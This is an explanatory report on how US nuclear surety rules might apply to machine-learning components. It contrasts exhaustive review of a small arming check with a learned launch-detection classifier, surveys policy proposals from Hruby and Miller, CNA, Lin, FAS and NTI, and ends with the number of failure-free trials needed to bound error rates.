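# Proposals for certifying machine-learning components under nuclear surety rules

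## What nuclear surety requires and how weapon software is reviewed

Nuclear surety is the body of rules, procedures and engineering that keeps nuclear weapons safe, secure and under the control of the people authorized to order their use. In the United States, it covers the switches inside a warhead, the crews who handle it, the aircraft or missile that carries it, and the software that connects them. The Department of Defense states in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it and never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason.

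These demands conflict, since a switch that ignores every stray signal may also ignore a genuine one. Engineers treat "always" as a question of reliability, the probability that the weapon performs as designed, and "never" as a question of safety, which concerns how things fail. The weapon has to be highly reliable only in the conditions of expected use, but it has to be safe even in a plane crash with no one there to intervene.

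Software reviews under nuclear surety rules assume that a person can read the program. Since about 2020, national laboratories, defence researchers and think tanks have proposed ways to judge machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from parameters that a computer has fitted to data. The standard those proposals would have to meet depends on what the existing rules require and on what a reviewer can conclude from reading code.

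### The four surety standards

The current standards come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department. There are four, and each calls for "positive measures", meaning design features, safeguards and procedures that exist expressly for safety, security or control. In plain words:

- A weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield.
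- Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
- No weapon may become prearmed or armed, or leave its launcher or aircraft, inadvertently. This applies in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones.
- Nobody may gain access or take action without authority, "by physical or digital means", in a way that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release.

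The mention of digital means is new. Deborah Rosenblum, then a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

All four standards use the word "prevent," which the 2024 instruction defines as minimizing the possibility that an event occurs, without implying absolute assurance. So even the strictest review of ordinary software is not expected to provide certainty, and it would be unfair to require perfection of a learned component when nothing else meets that standard.

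The Department of Defense, which newer federal documents call the Department of War, sets these standards and has custody of the weapons for most of their lives. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, designs and builds the weapons. Each military service writes its own detailed criteria and grants nuclear certification, the official finding that a procedure, a crew, a piece of equipment or a program can safely perform its nuclear task. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a public Department of the Air Force manual amended in 2022, gives detailed criteria for software.

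### The numerical criteria

The four standards are qualitative. Numerical requirements apply to the design of the weapon itself, and the design rules distinguish between normal and abnormal environments. A normal environment is one that planners expect the weapon to encounter in storage, transport and use, and to survive without losing reliability. The Department of Defense's handbook gives as examples the jolt of a missile launch and the shock of dropping the weapon's container from a height of up to two inches. An abnormal environment is a credible accident or attack, such as a vehicle crash, a lightning strike, a fire aboard ship or a bullet impact. The weapon need not work after such an event, but it must stay safe.

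The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order dated August 2026, is the newest official statement of the numerical safety limits. In a normal environment, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, it must not exceed one in a million for each credible accident or exposure. A third requirement, called one-point safety, is that if the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The Department of Defense's handbook gives the same three figures and applies them to every US nuclear weapon.

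Designers pursue these figures largely with physical parts. A barrier encloses the components that a detonation needs, so that lightning or a power surge cannot reach them. Gateways in the barrier, called stronglinks, open only to a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, which engineers choose because natural events are very unlikely to produce it. Other parts, called weaklinks, fail at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglinks do, and a weapon with a failed weaklink cannot detonate. Modern firing systems have two independent stronglinks, one for a signal of human intent and one for the expected flight path. As an illustration, if each stronglink failed in one accident out of a thousand and the failures were independent, both would fail in one accident out of a million. That calculation would not hold if a single flaw could defeat both.

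The figures apply to the weapon and are easily misapplied to software. The two limits on premature detonation hold only "prior to receipt of the enabling input stimuli", which are the signals and conditions that operate the weapon's safety devices. If faulty software on an aircraft generated a valid signal of human intent, one of those devices would open as designed. The flight-path stronglink would still be a barrier to detonation, but the one-in-a-billion limit does not cover how often the aircraft's software makes that mistake.

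Numerical requirements extend beyond the warhead. In a companion manual on whole weapon systems, the Department of the Air Force (2023) has one table of them for the inadvertent activation of critical functions and another for unintended nuclear yield. But the software manual sets no permitted failure probability for a program. It does require developers to define maximum acceptable rates of transient, recoverable faults, but its other requirements concern what the code may and may not do. Anyone who wants to certify a component by measuring its error rate therefore has no rate in the software rules to compare it with, and the figures for the weapon are too small to confirm by trials alone.

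### Critical functions and critical signals

When surety reviewers examine a bomber's software, they concentrate on critical functions, those whose failure or misuse could contribute directly to the arming, release, launch or detonation of a weapon. The Air Force defines a critical function more briefly as one that readies a nuclear weapon for use. The messages that switch these functions on or off are called critical signals. They include the signals that authorize a weapon's use or that prearm, arm, launch or release it; the safing command, which returns it to a safe state; and the checks on its navigation that must succeed before its fuze can operate.

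Every critical signal is supposed to begin with human intent, meaning an action by an authorized person. It then travels through switches, processors and data buses to the critical function. A component along the way counts as affecting the signal only if it can interpret the signal, or can alter it in a way that causes a wrong activation or blocks a return to safety. The Department of the Air Force gives the example of a converter that changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the signal is encrypted and the converter cannot interpret it, the converter cannot meaningfully change it, and reviewers can treat the converter as having no safety impact.

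The rules also treat some software failures as more serious than others. If software fails to pass on an order to arm, the weapon becomes less reliable but no less safe, whereas failing to pass on the crew's withdrawal of consent makes it less safe. One design that the Air Force suggests is a small separate device that only checks for a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and deactivates all critical functions if the message stops. The main processor can then be large and complicated, because much of what must be proved now concerns the small device.

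### How reviewers examine the code

The review begins with the office that runs the weapon program tracing each critical signal from the human action to the function it activates. The office lists every component on the path and what that component could do to the signal, which determines how much scrutiny the component gets. Software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal should go through the most demanding process, a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. So should software that shares memory with it, since a fault in one could corrupt the other. Much of the software that only carries signals or targeting data gets a less demanding evaluation. For certain updates to neighbouring software, developers need only rerun tests to show that they have not affected anything critical.

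In a cross-check analysis, the reviewers must show that the software does its job and that it performs authorized functions only when authorized, "and nothing else". They look for sabotage as well as mistakes, so they belong to an organization that is managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. A developer must wait at least three years, or one full release cycle if that is longer, before bringing a former reviewer onto the same program. Reviewers keep their test methods from the developer and report any sign of sabotage directly to the Air Force's nuclear safety office.

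In rough outline, reviewers first derive detailed requirements from the surety rules and link each one to the procedures that will check it. They then evaluate the source code, which must be "intelligible and easily audited" even if a tool generated it. They may use models and design documents to help, but may not base the evaluation on them alone. Next, they run the software on the hardware it will use in service, or on equivalent hardware. Finally, they rebuild the program from the source code and compare the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered, to ensure that the program they approve is the one the Air Force installs.

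Many of the coding rules help reviewers predict a program's behaviour from its source code. Programs may not modify their own instructions. They may not contain unused code, which could hide something, or global variables, which distant parts of a program can change. They may not allocate new memory after starting up, and they must occupy the same memory addresses on every run. New software must be written in Ada, C or C++. Software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands also may not use anything that makes the order of execution unpredictable, including any algorithm that uses random execution.

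The core of this process is deterministic code review, which means examining a program's written instructions, path by path, to show what it will and will not do for every permitted input. Actual reviews approach this ideal to different degrees. The Air Force advises that inspection and analysis are generally suitable for showing compliance, but that methods which run the software are more likely to expose anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems. At least one rule does require completeness. Some memory chips move data around to spread out wear, and the Air Force bans this for data that can directly affect critical software, unless developers test the translation between addresses for every possible combination.

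These rules may soon change. Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the Air Force Safety Center had gathered more than 80 weapons safety experts for a three-day rewrite of the manual. In a June 2025 photo caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the U.S. Air Force said publication was expected later that year. In mid-2026 the public edition was still the one with the 2022 amendments.

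### A check that a reviewer can exhaust

The ten lines of C below show what this kind of review can deliver at its best. The example is invented and much simpler than anything in service. It permits an arming signal only if the operator has given consent, the system has accepted an authorization, and the self-test has found no fault.

```c
bool permit_arming(bool consent,
                   bool authorized,
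                   bool no_fault)
{
    bool permit = false;
    if (consent && authorized && no_fault) {
        permit = true;
    }
    return permit;
}
```

The example follows a real rule that software may originate or pass on a critical signal only if all applicable preconditions hold. Each of the three conditions is either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases, and a reviewer can write out all of them.

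| Consent given | Authorization accepted | No fault found | Arming permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Testing all eight cases covers every possible input, so the reviewer does not have to estimate how often the check will fail on untested inputs.

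In real software, the Air Force does not let programmers represent a critical state as a single one or zero, because one flipped bit would turn "no" into "yes". They must use complex patterns of bits, different enough that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid value into another. If each of the three conditions arrived as a 32-bit pattern, the number of possible inputs would rise from 8 to 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28. The reviewer would not need to list them all, because the code would compare each pattern with the one value that means "yes" and treat every other value as "no". Reading that comparison reduces the inputs to the same eight cases. The main advantage of readable instructions is that they let a person reason about inputs in groups, including inputs that no one will ever test.

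The table shows that the function is correct if its three inputs are accurate, but not that the self-test finds every fault or that the program sets "authorized" properly. Those parts need their own reviews, and the Air Force will not certify pieces of critical software in isolation, because they can interact. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, does not need certification. Developers are instead supposed to use mature tools from reputable suppliers and buy them without revealing that they are for a nuclear weapon.

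### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe traditional programming as deductive, because programmers write the rules that govern a system's behaviour, and machine learning as inductive, because a training procedure derives the rules from examples.

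Take a classifier that flags missile launches in images from an infrared sensor. This is also an invented example, and a small one. Each image is a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, so the classifier receives 4,096 brightness values. It passes them to 100 simple computing units, each of which multiplies every brightness value by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total:

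output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here the x's are the brightness values, the w's are that unit's weights, and b is one more adjustable number. A final unit combines the 100 outputs in the same way to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags a launch. The classifier has 409,801 adjustable numbers in total, which is tiny by current standards.

No programmer chooses those numbers. Training starts with random ones and a large set of images that people have labelled "launch" or "no launch". The training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the score is from the correct label, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

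new w = old w − η × (change in error per unit change in w)

The factor η sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the classifier labels most of the training images correctly, and the engineers freeze the weights.

A reviewer could read the program that runs this classifier and confirm that its few loops multiply and add correctly. But the same program would find ships or clouds if it were given different weights. Everything specific to missile launches is in the 409,801 weights, and a single weight, such as −0.0317, does not correspond to any condition or rule that a person could check. Training again from a different random start would produce different weights, which might give the same answer on nearly every image. Reading the program also does not reduce the inputs to a few cases, as it did with the bit patterns. With 256 levels of brightness per pixel, there are about 10^9864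 possible images.

Once the engineers have frozen the weights, the classifier can be as deterministic as the ten-line check, giving the same score for the same image every time, so randomness is not the problem. The rules cover the weights even though they are data rather than code, because the Air Force's definition of software includes external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. The requirement that reviewers be able to understand what they audit refers to source code. A file of weights is not obviously source code, but the purpose of the requirement seems to apply to it too.

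Even if someone found a way to read the weights, reviewers would still lack a specification to compare them with. For the ten-line check, the reviewer compares the code with a single sentence that states the correct behaviour. Nobody has a comparable sentence for which arrangements of 4,096 brightness values are missile launches. If they did, a programmer could write it as code, and there would be little reason to train a model. Tambon and colleagues point out that the specification of a learned component has to cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code, which puts it outside most existing software standards. When they reviewed the field in 2021, they found that no certification method for such systems existed.

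The classifier and the check would also be in different places. The classifier would flag launches as part of warning, which belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders. An officer who sees the flag still has to decide what it means, and the flag by itself does not arm a weapon. Under the Air Force's definitions, the classifier would become nuclear critical software only if its output could affect a critical signal, for example if someone made "launch detected" a fourth condition in the ten-line check. The table would then have sixteen rows, which are still easy to list, but the value of "launch detected" in a given case would depend on the classifier's 409,801 weights.

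## Official rules and policy proposals based on expert judgement

If the Air Force wanted to put the launch-flagging classifier into service, an examiner would need a rule for deciding whether it is acceptable. The main public surety documents contain no such rule for machine-learning components. Experts outside government have published several proposals since 2021, but these mostly concern where to use AI and who should oversee it, so an examiner would have trouble using any of them to pass or fail a particular model.

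### What the surety documents contain

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, with amendments up to 2021) sets out a clear procedure for certifying software. The office that runs the weapon program designs and tests the software and submits the data. An independent technical reviewer chosen by the military department then makes a recommendation. The military department either certifies the software or sends the package back for more work.

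These procedures do not mention machine learning, but two of them would affect a learned component. Any modification that could degrade surety requires a new certification. Retraining a classifier can change all of its weights, so a developer who retrained one every few months would probably need a new certification each time. The manual also lets a surety group, with members from the services, Strategic Command and other agencies, draft safety rules that allow a system to keep operating with a known vulnerability. Officials who distrusted a learned component could therefore restrict its use instead of removing it.

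The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, which contains the newest version of the four surety standards, does not mention AI or machine learning either. It uses the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies" only in connection with threats. Its changes take effect only after the department and the services have revised their manuals. The public editions of the 2014 manual and the Air Force's software manual still have the older fourth standard, which calls for adequate security but does not mention digital access. This omission matters for learned components because anyone tampering with their training data would do so digitally.

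The Department of Energy's even newer order, from August 2026, also does not mention AI. Its closest concept is "digital assurance", which means measures that keep digital technologies working as required and protect them from subversion. The department's examples include software, processors and memory devices, but not trained models. For work on nuclear explosives, the order calls for two independent positive measures against each credible accident and gives passive features priority over active ones. That wording does not rule out using a learned component, such as a camera system that spots a misplaced tool, as one of the two measures, though it would rank below a physical barrier.

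The Department of the Air Force's software manual has chapters on programming languages, memory and programmable chips, but no chapter or heading for machine learning. Its scope is wide enough to include a file of model weights. The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear branch decides which requirements apply to each item, so it would probably make a separate ruling on the first learned component. Software for certain systems in nuclear weapon facilities is exempt from the manual's criteria if it has been on the market for at least five years and the facility uses it as its designers intended. A commercial product containing a trained model could already qualify for this exemption. A rewrite of the manual began in 2025. Segura reported that it should help the rules keep up with "emerging technology" but did not mention AI.

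The existing rules neither ban nor explicitly permit learned components. Officials wrote them for other software, but a learned component would satisfy some of them easily. A classifier with frozen weights, for example, does not modify its own instructions and can occupy the same memory addresses on every run. The rules that depend on a reviewer understanding what the program does are harder to satisfy.

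Some of the relevant rules are also secret. The order of August 2026 has a classified attachment on use control, and the 2024 instruction refers the safety and security of nuclear command and control to a classified directive. The launch-flagging classifier would belong to the warning system, so any rules about it are likely to be in that directive. Officials may have criteria for learned components that outsiders cannot see, but the public record contains no pass-or-fail surety criterion for such components.

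### What Congress and the White House have said

Congress has addressed the subject directly, though only in general terms. In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets military policy, it declared that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three of these safeguards: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". These roughly match the three conditions in the ten-line check (a working system, an accepted authorization and an operator's consent). Congress also called for particular care that AI and machine learning tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

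Advocates describe the provision differently. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says it directs that nuclear weapons remain under meaningful human control. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, emphasizes that the policy allows AI in early warning as long as people make the critical decisions. Encode's description seems closer to the wording of the policy statement, which protects human action in carrying out a decision and leaves open how machines may inform it. The classifier is permissible under that reading.

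Whichever reading is right, section 1638 would not help an examiner much. Its official title, as given in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, begins with "Sense of Congress". Such provisions normally express an opinion and create no enforceable duty. The policy statement says what AI "should not" do, but it doesn't assign anyone to check or describe a test. An examiner might cite it against a learned component that authenticated launch orders, but couldn't use it to tell a good launch classifier from a bad one.

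Later measures have not filled the gap, as far as the public summaries show. The act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's list of the act's notable AI governance provisions includes a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the listed provisions is specific to nuclear command, although a minor clause elsewhere in the act could be.

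The White House has mainly pushed for faster AI adoption. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum of June 5, 2026 to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. He also gave it 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems so that AI respects the chain of command. That directive is separate from the surety rules.

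An older promise might apply to the classifier more directly. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Department of Defense committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A launch warning informs such a decision. But Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), points out that nobody has made clear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data. He also describes a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the president. This chain would technically satisfy the promise because a human would still make the final decision, even though the president would have no information except the machine's output.

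### How far the Pentagon has gone

The best recent account suggests that the Pentagon is not rushing to put AI into nuclear operations, which makes the lack of rules less alarming. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that this work was "clearly taking a back seat". They reported that the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. They gave cybersecurity for NC3 as their example of continuing progress on the nuclear side.

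The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that simpler forms of AI are already in use in parts of nuclear command, control, and communications, including early-warning sensors. Lin, however, wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any specific country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI. The memo does not name a system, and a "simpler form" could mean rules that programmers wrote by hand, which reviewers can read like any other code.

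AI adoption is easier to see in weapons development. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) unveiled an AI-enabled flight test vehicle in June 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle*, 2026). A nominee to the agency saw uses for AI in discovering materials, optimizing designs and manufacturing parts (Washington Times, 2025). In this kind of work, engineers can usually check a model's suggestion by experiment before anything enters the stockpile, an opportunity that officers don't have when they receive a launch warning.

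### Proposals that sort uses by risk

Several experts have tried to separate the uses of AI that seem tolerable from those that do not. Hruby and Miller (2021) made an early and detailed attempt in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other catastrophic threats. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, and later ran the NNSA. The other proposals here come from policy organizations and from Lin, a researcher at Stanford University.

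Hruby and Miller considered how AI might be used in nuclear weapon systems over the following ten years. They judged it relatively low-risk to use AI to make communications more reliable or to support decisions, though they wanted more technical research even on these uses. They advised against automated retaliatory launch and called for a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until people understand the technology better. Their summary lists early warning as a possible use of AI but doesn't class it as either low-risk or a use to avoid, so it offers no judgement on the launch-flagging classifier, where one would be most useful.

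Their discussion of technical risks is more helpful here because some of it concerns launch detection. Learned components tend to fail badly in situations that their training data did not cover. Engineers have recordings of ballistic missile launches, but for newer or less-tested missiles they may have to add simulated data based on the physics of rocket combustion. There are also very few examples of a warning system failing. A classifier trained partly on simulations would learn their errors, and testing it on more simulated images from the same source would not reveal them.

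Hruby and Miller also came close to proposing a test. They wrote that engineers should test AI rigorously before anyone deploys it in a nuclear weapon system, and keep checking it afterward. The tests before deployment should cover data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training data, and spoofing, in which an enemy designs inputs to fool the model. But they added that methods for testing AI were in the very early stages and had to improve before military use would be safe. An examiner who followed this advice in 2021 would have rejected the classifier and every other learned component. The paper's summary and technical discussion do not define how good the methods would have to become before an examiner could approve one.

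Hruby and Miller's main technical recommendation was that the US national security establishment prioritize research on "low technical risk approaches" and "fail-safe protocols", and publish the results where security allows. One low-risk approach would be to avoid machine learning. Hruby and Miller cite earlier analysts who expected AI in nuclear systems to consist mostly of hand-written rules, because the consequences of failure are so severe. Reviewers could examine such rules with existing methods.

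A fail-safe protocol is harder to imagine for the classifier. A fail-safe device enters a safe state when it breaks, which for a warhead means not detonating. A launch detector has no obvious safe state, because it might miss an attack if it breaks and stays silent, or help start a war if it breaks and raises the alarm. The best available option may be for the classifier to signal that it has failed, so that officers turn to their other sensors. That only works if the classifier can detect its own failure, and a model can give a confident wrong answer when given an unfamiliar image.

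*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider set of risks. The researchers, from CNA, a research organization that advises the US government, wrote it for the State Department's arms control bureau. They reviewed the literature, catalogued how the United States, Russia and China were using AI, and imagined what the three countries' AI-enabled nuclear forces might look like around 2035. They then held two one-day workshops where experts on AI and nuclear policy discussed how those forces might interact in a crisis.

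The study grouped the ways AI could increase nuclear risk under three headings. Technical challenges include poor training data, tools poorly suited to their tasks, enemy interference, and unpredictable interactions among several AI systems. Human factors include misplaced trust, loss of skill, and less time for decisions. The third, "leader calculus", concerns how leaders might act when they cannot tell how AI has affected the military balance. Alongside accidental and unauthorized use, the study counted a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons as a risk, which matches the surety principle that weapons must work when ordered. It also listed ways AI could reduce risk, including by improving surety.

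An examiner could use the list of technical challenges as a decent set of questions about the classifier, but it doesn't specify which answers are good enough. McDonnell and colleagues recommended effort at three levels: measures specific to nuclear operations, work with the rest of the military on shared problems, and basic research with industry, universities and other governments. They reasoned that civilian and conventional military AI will shape whatever ends up in nuclear systems. That seems right, but their recommendations are about where to direct money and attention, and their client does not certify weapon software.

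### Lin's conditions, applied to the classifier

Lin's five principles for policymakers come closest to a checklist that an examiner could fill in. Lin argues that humans should remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. A country should assess AI together with the rest of its nuclear posture. It should not count on international agreements to limit AI in nuclear systems, because inspectors could not verify compliance. It can reduce the risks of its own AI through restraint, and it can use AI to strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

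Under the principle of restraint, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to the launch-flagging classifier. The answers are a rough judgement, and Lin did not consider this example.

| Lin's condition | The launch-flagging classifier |
|---|---|
| Stakes are low and mistakes do little harm | No. A false alarm could contribute to a decision to launch |
| The commercial world is pursuing something similar | Partly. Image classifiers are common, but few businesses need to detect missiles |
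| People have adequate time to review the output | Hardly. Officers would have minutes |
| A clear ground truth exists | Mostly. A missile launch either happened or did not, though there are no examples of a real nuclear attack |
| The system can operate without the AI | Yes, if officers still receive the raw images and radar data |
| Mechanisms exist to limit the worst consequences | Depends on what independent checks come after the flag |

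The classifier meets perhaps two or three of the six conditions, or four with a careful design. Lin sets no minimum number. He calls the conditions "incommensurate", meaning they can't be added up on a common scale, and suggests that policymakers consider them together. The more conditions hold, the more likely the application makes sense. Two examiners could therefore agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether to approve the classifier.

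Listing the stakes as one condition among six is also odd, because an application could meet the other five and still be capable of starting a nuclear war. Lin seems aware of this. He notes that an AI for launching missiles would be less risky if there were a way to disable missiles after an accidental launch, but immediately adds that this does not mean anyone should build it. The conditions are useful for comparing two uses, or two designs for the same use, but they do not establish that the better one is safe enough.

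Another of Lin's arguments raises a problem for any attempt to certify the classifier by itself. In November 1979, someone inadvertently loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic training tape contains exactly the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Recognizing the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. A classifier that never mislabelled an image would have failed in the same way, as would conventional software that processed the data correctly, and the ten-line check has the same weakness.

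The other argument is that the danger of a false alarm from the classifier depends on nuclear posture. Some countries may plan to launch their missiles on warning, before an attacker's weapons can destroy them. A false alarm is much more dangerous under that policy than under a policy of waiting for detonations. Getting rid of vulnerable missiles in silos would reduce the danger without any change to the classifier. An examiner who sees only the software cannot judge this part of the risk, and other people make the decisions about missile forces.

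Lin's last principle could bring learned components into surety in another way. He suggests that AI might help to monitor people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, flagging concerns for human review, and might recognize authorized people by their walk before letting them in. A recognition system at the door of a weapon storage site would bear directly on the surety standard against unauthorized access. It would also be easier to assess than the launch classifier, because guards could test it every day on real people, including recruited impostors.

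### Who would write and apply a test

The memo from the Federation of American Scientists, written by a fellow in a program on AI safety policy, is the most specific about who should do the work. It proposes that five bodies write a standard framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and in the care of the nuclear stockpile: the Pentagon offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy, Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA, and the NNSA. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework with Strategic Command. The memo also proposes that this office and DARPA join the Nuclear Weapons Council, or at least attend one of its subcommittees. The council is where the defence and energy departments agree on military requirements and on trade-offs in modernization.

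The memo proposes three kinds of assessment. Evaluators would measure how often a model produces false content, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of which might be highly sensitive. They would observe operators using the system under realistic conditions, such as fatigue, distraction or pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the system and its operators together. Reviews would be stricter for systems whose failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence. A model of how warheads age would get a lighter review, though the memo warns that an insecure one could still leak secrets about weapon design.

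This would give an examiner evidence about the classifier, which most of the other proposals would not. But the memo sets no passing score for any of the assessments and leaves the five bodies to write the framework. Some of its concerns also apply more to chatbots than to sensors. For example, a launch classifier cannot invent false text, although a false alarm is a similar error.

A more serious problem is that the memo leaves the military departments, which now certify weapon software under the Department of Defense's manual, out of the bodies that would write or apply the framework. Strategic Command would help apply it, but it also operates the nuclear forces and would use the AI. The Air Force's rule on independent reviewers is aimed at developers, not users, but a command that wants a new capability may judge it less strictly than an outsider would. The departments could fix this by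 adopting the framework as part of their own certification and having an outside team run the tests.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent studies that a government repeats periodically to assess whether its nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organization, argued in September 2026 that every country with nuclear weapons needs a new generation of these reviews that takes AI into account.

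Williams reasons that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. AI may undermine all these assumptions. It can also influence many parts of a nuclear system at once, through intelligence analysis, targeting or cyber operations, whereas older technology tended to be a separate piece of hardware. The people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. Williams considers promises of human control insufficient if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI speeds up a crisis so much that they have to rely on them.

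A review of this breadth could catch problems that a software examiner would miss. Reviewers might find that the launch classifier and a supposedly independent intelligence tool had learned from the same data and would make the same mistakes. But the review would happen only periodically and would cover the whole nuclear enterprise. It would also depend on others to supply the technical method. Even an independent panel could not adequately test a learned component if engineers had no way to do so.

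### Are broad principles a good place to start?

Good arguments support settling principles before tests. The surety program already has this structure, with detailed criteria under four short standards. Principles can also rule out some uses without measurement. Hruby and Miller did not need to know the error rate of an automated retaliation system to advise against building one. If officials set a pass mark while testing methods are immature, it might do harm, because developers would then build models to do well on a poor test.

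Much of the danger also lies outside the model. Lin's points about the training tape and launching on warning would hold even for a classifier that had never made an error, so an official who began with error rates might overlook them.

Most of these proposals would treat a good classifier and a bad one alike. An examiner using Lin's six conditions would probably give the same answers for a launch-flagging classifier that misses one launch in ten as for one that misses one in ten thousand, because the stakes, the related commercial systems and the few minutes for human review are the same. Section 1638 does not distinguish between the two either. The assessments that Hruby and Miller and the Federation of American Scientists recommend could reveal the difference, but someone would still have to decide whether one miss in ten thousand is acceptable.

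If a programmer changed one "and" to "or" in the ten-line check, a reviewer would see a different result in the table of eight cases and reject the program. An equally important change could be hidden among the classifier's 409,801 weights, and none of these proposals includes a method that would be sure to find it.

Most of these proposals were written to advise policymakers on which uses of AI to pursue, and they do that reasonably well. Their advice could keep the most dangerous ideas from reaching an examiner. For components that do reach one, other researchers have suggested a numerical limit on launch risk, and Sandia has developed ways of grading the evidence for a model. An examiner would need at least limits on the classifier's rates of missed launches and false alarms, and enough test results to show that it stays below them.

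## Statistical testing against surety probabilities

An examiner can test the launch-flagging classifier by feeding it images with known labels and counting the errors, without interpreting any of its 409,801 weights. That makes testing the most natural way to judge a learned component, and it works well for modest error limits. The closest official limits are the surety probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, which apply to weapons rather than software. Testing to that standard takes an enormous number of images.

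### The bound from failure-free tests

Let p be the unknown probability that the classifier gets an image wrong. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets n images right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The examiner wants to know how large p could be before such a clean record became very unlikely, and by convention draws the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

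p ≈ 3/n

The simplest form of statistical assurance is an upper bound on a failure probability, with a stated confidence. If a component passes n trials without a failure, its failure probability p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a larger p would produce such a run less than one time in twenty.

If the test produces one error, the examiner has to consider the chance of seeing either no errors or one, which is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). Setting that to 0.05 gives p ≈ 4.74/n, so the same claim needs nearly 60% more trials than it would with no errors.

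| Limit on p | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

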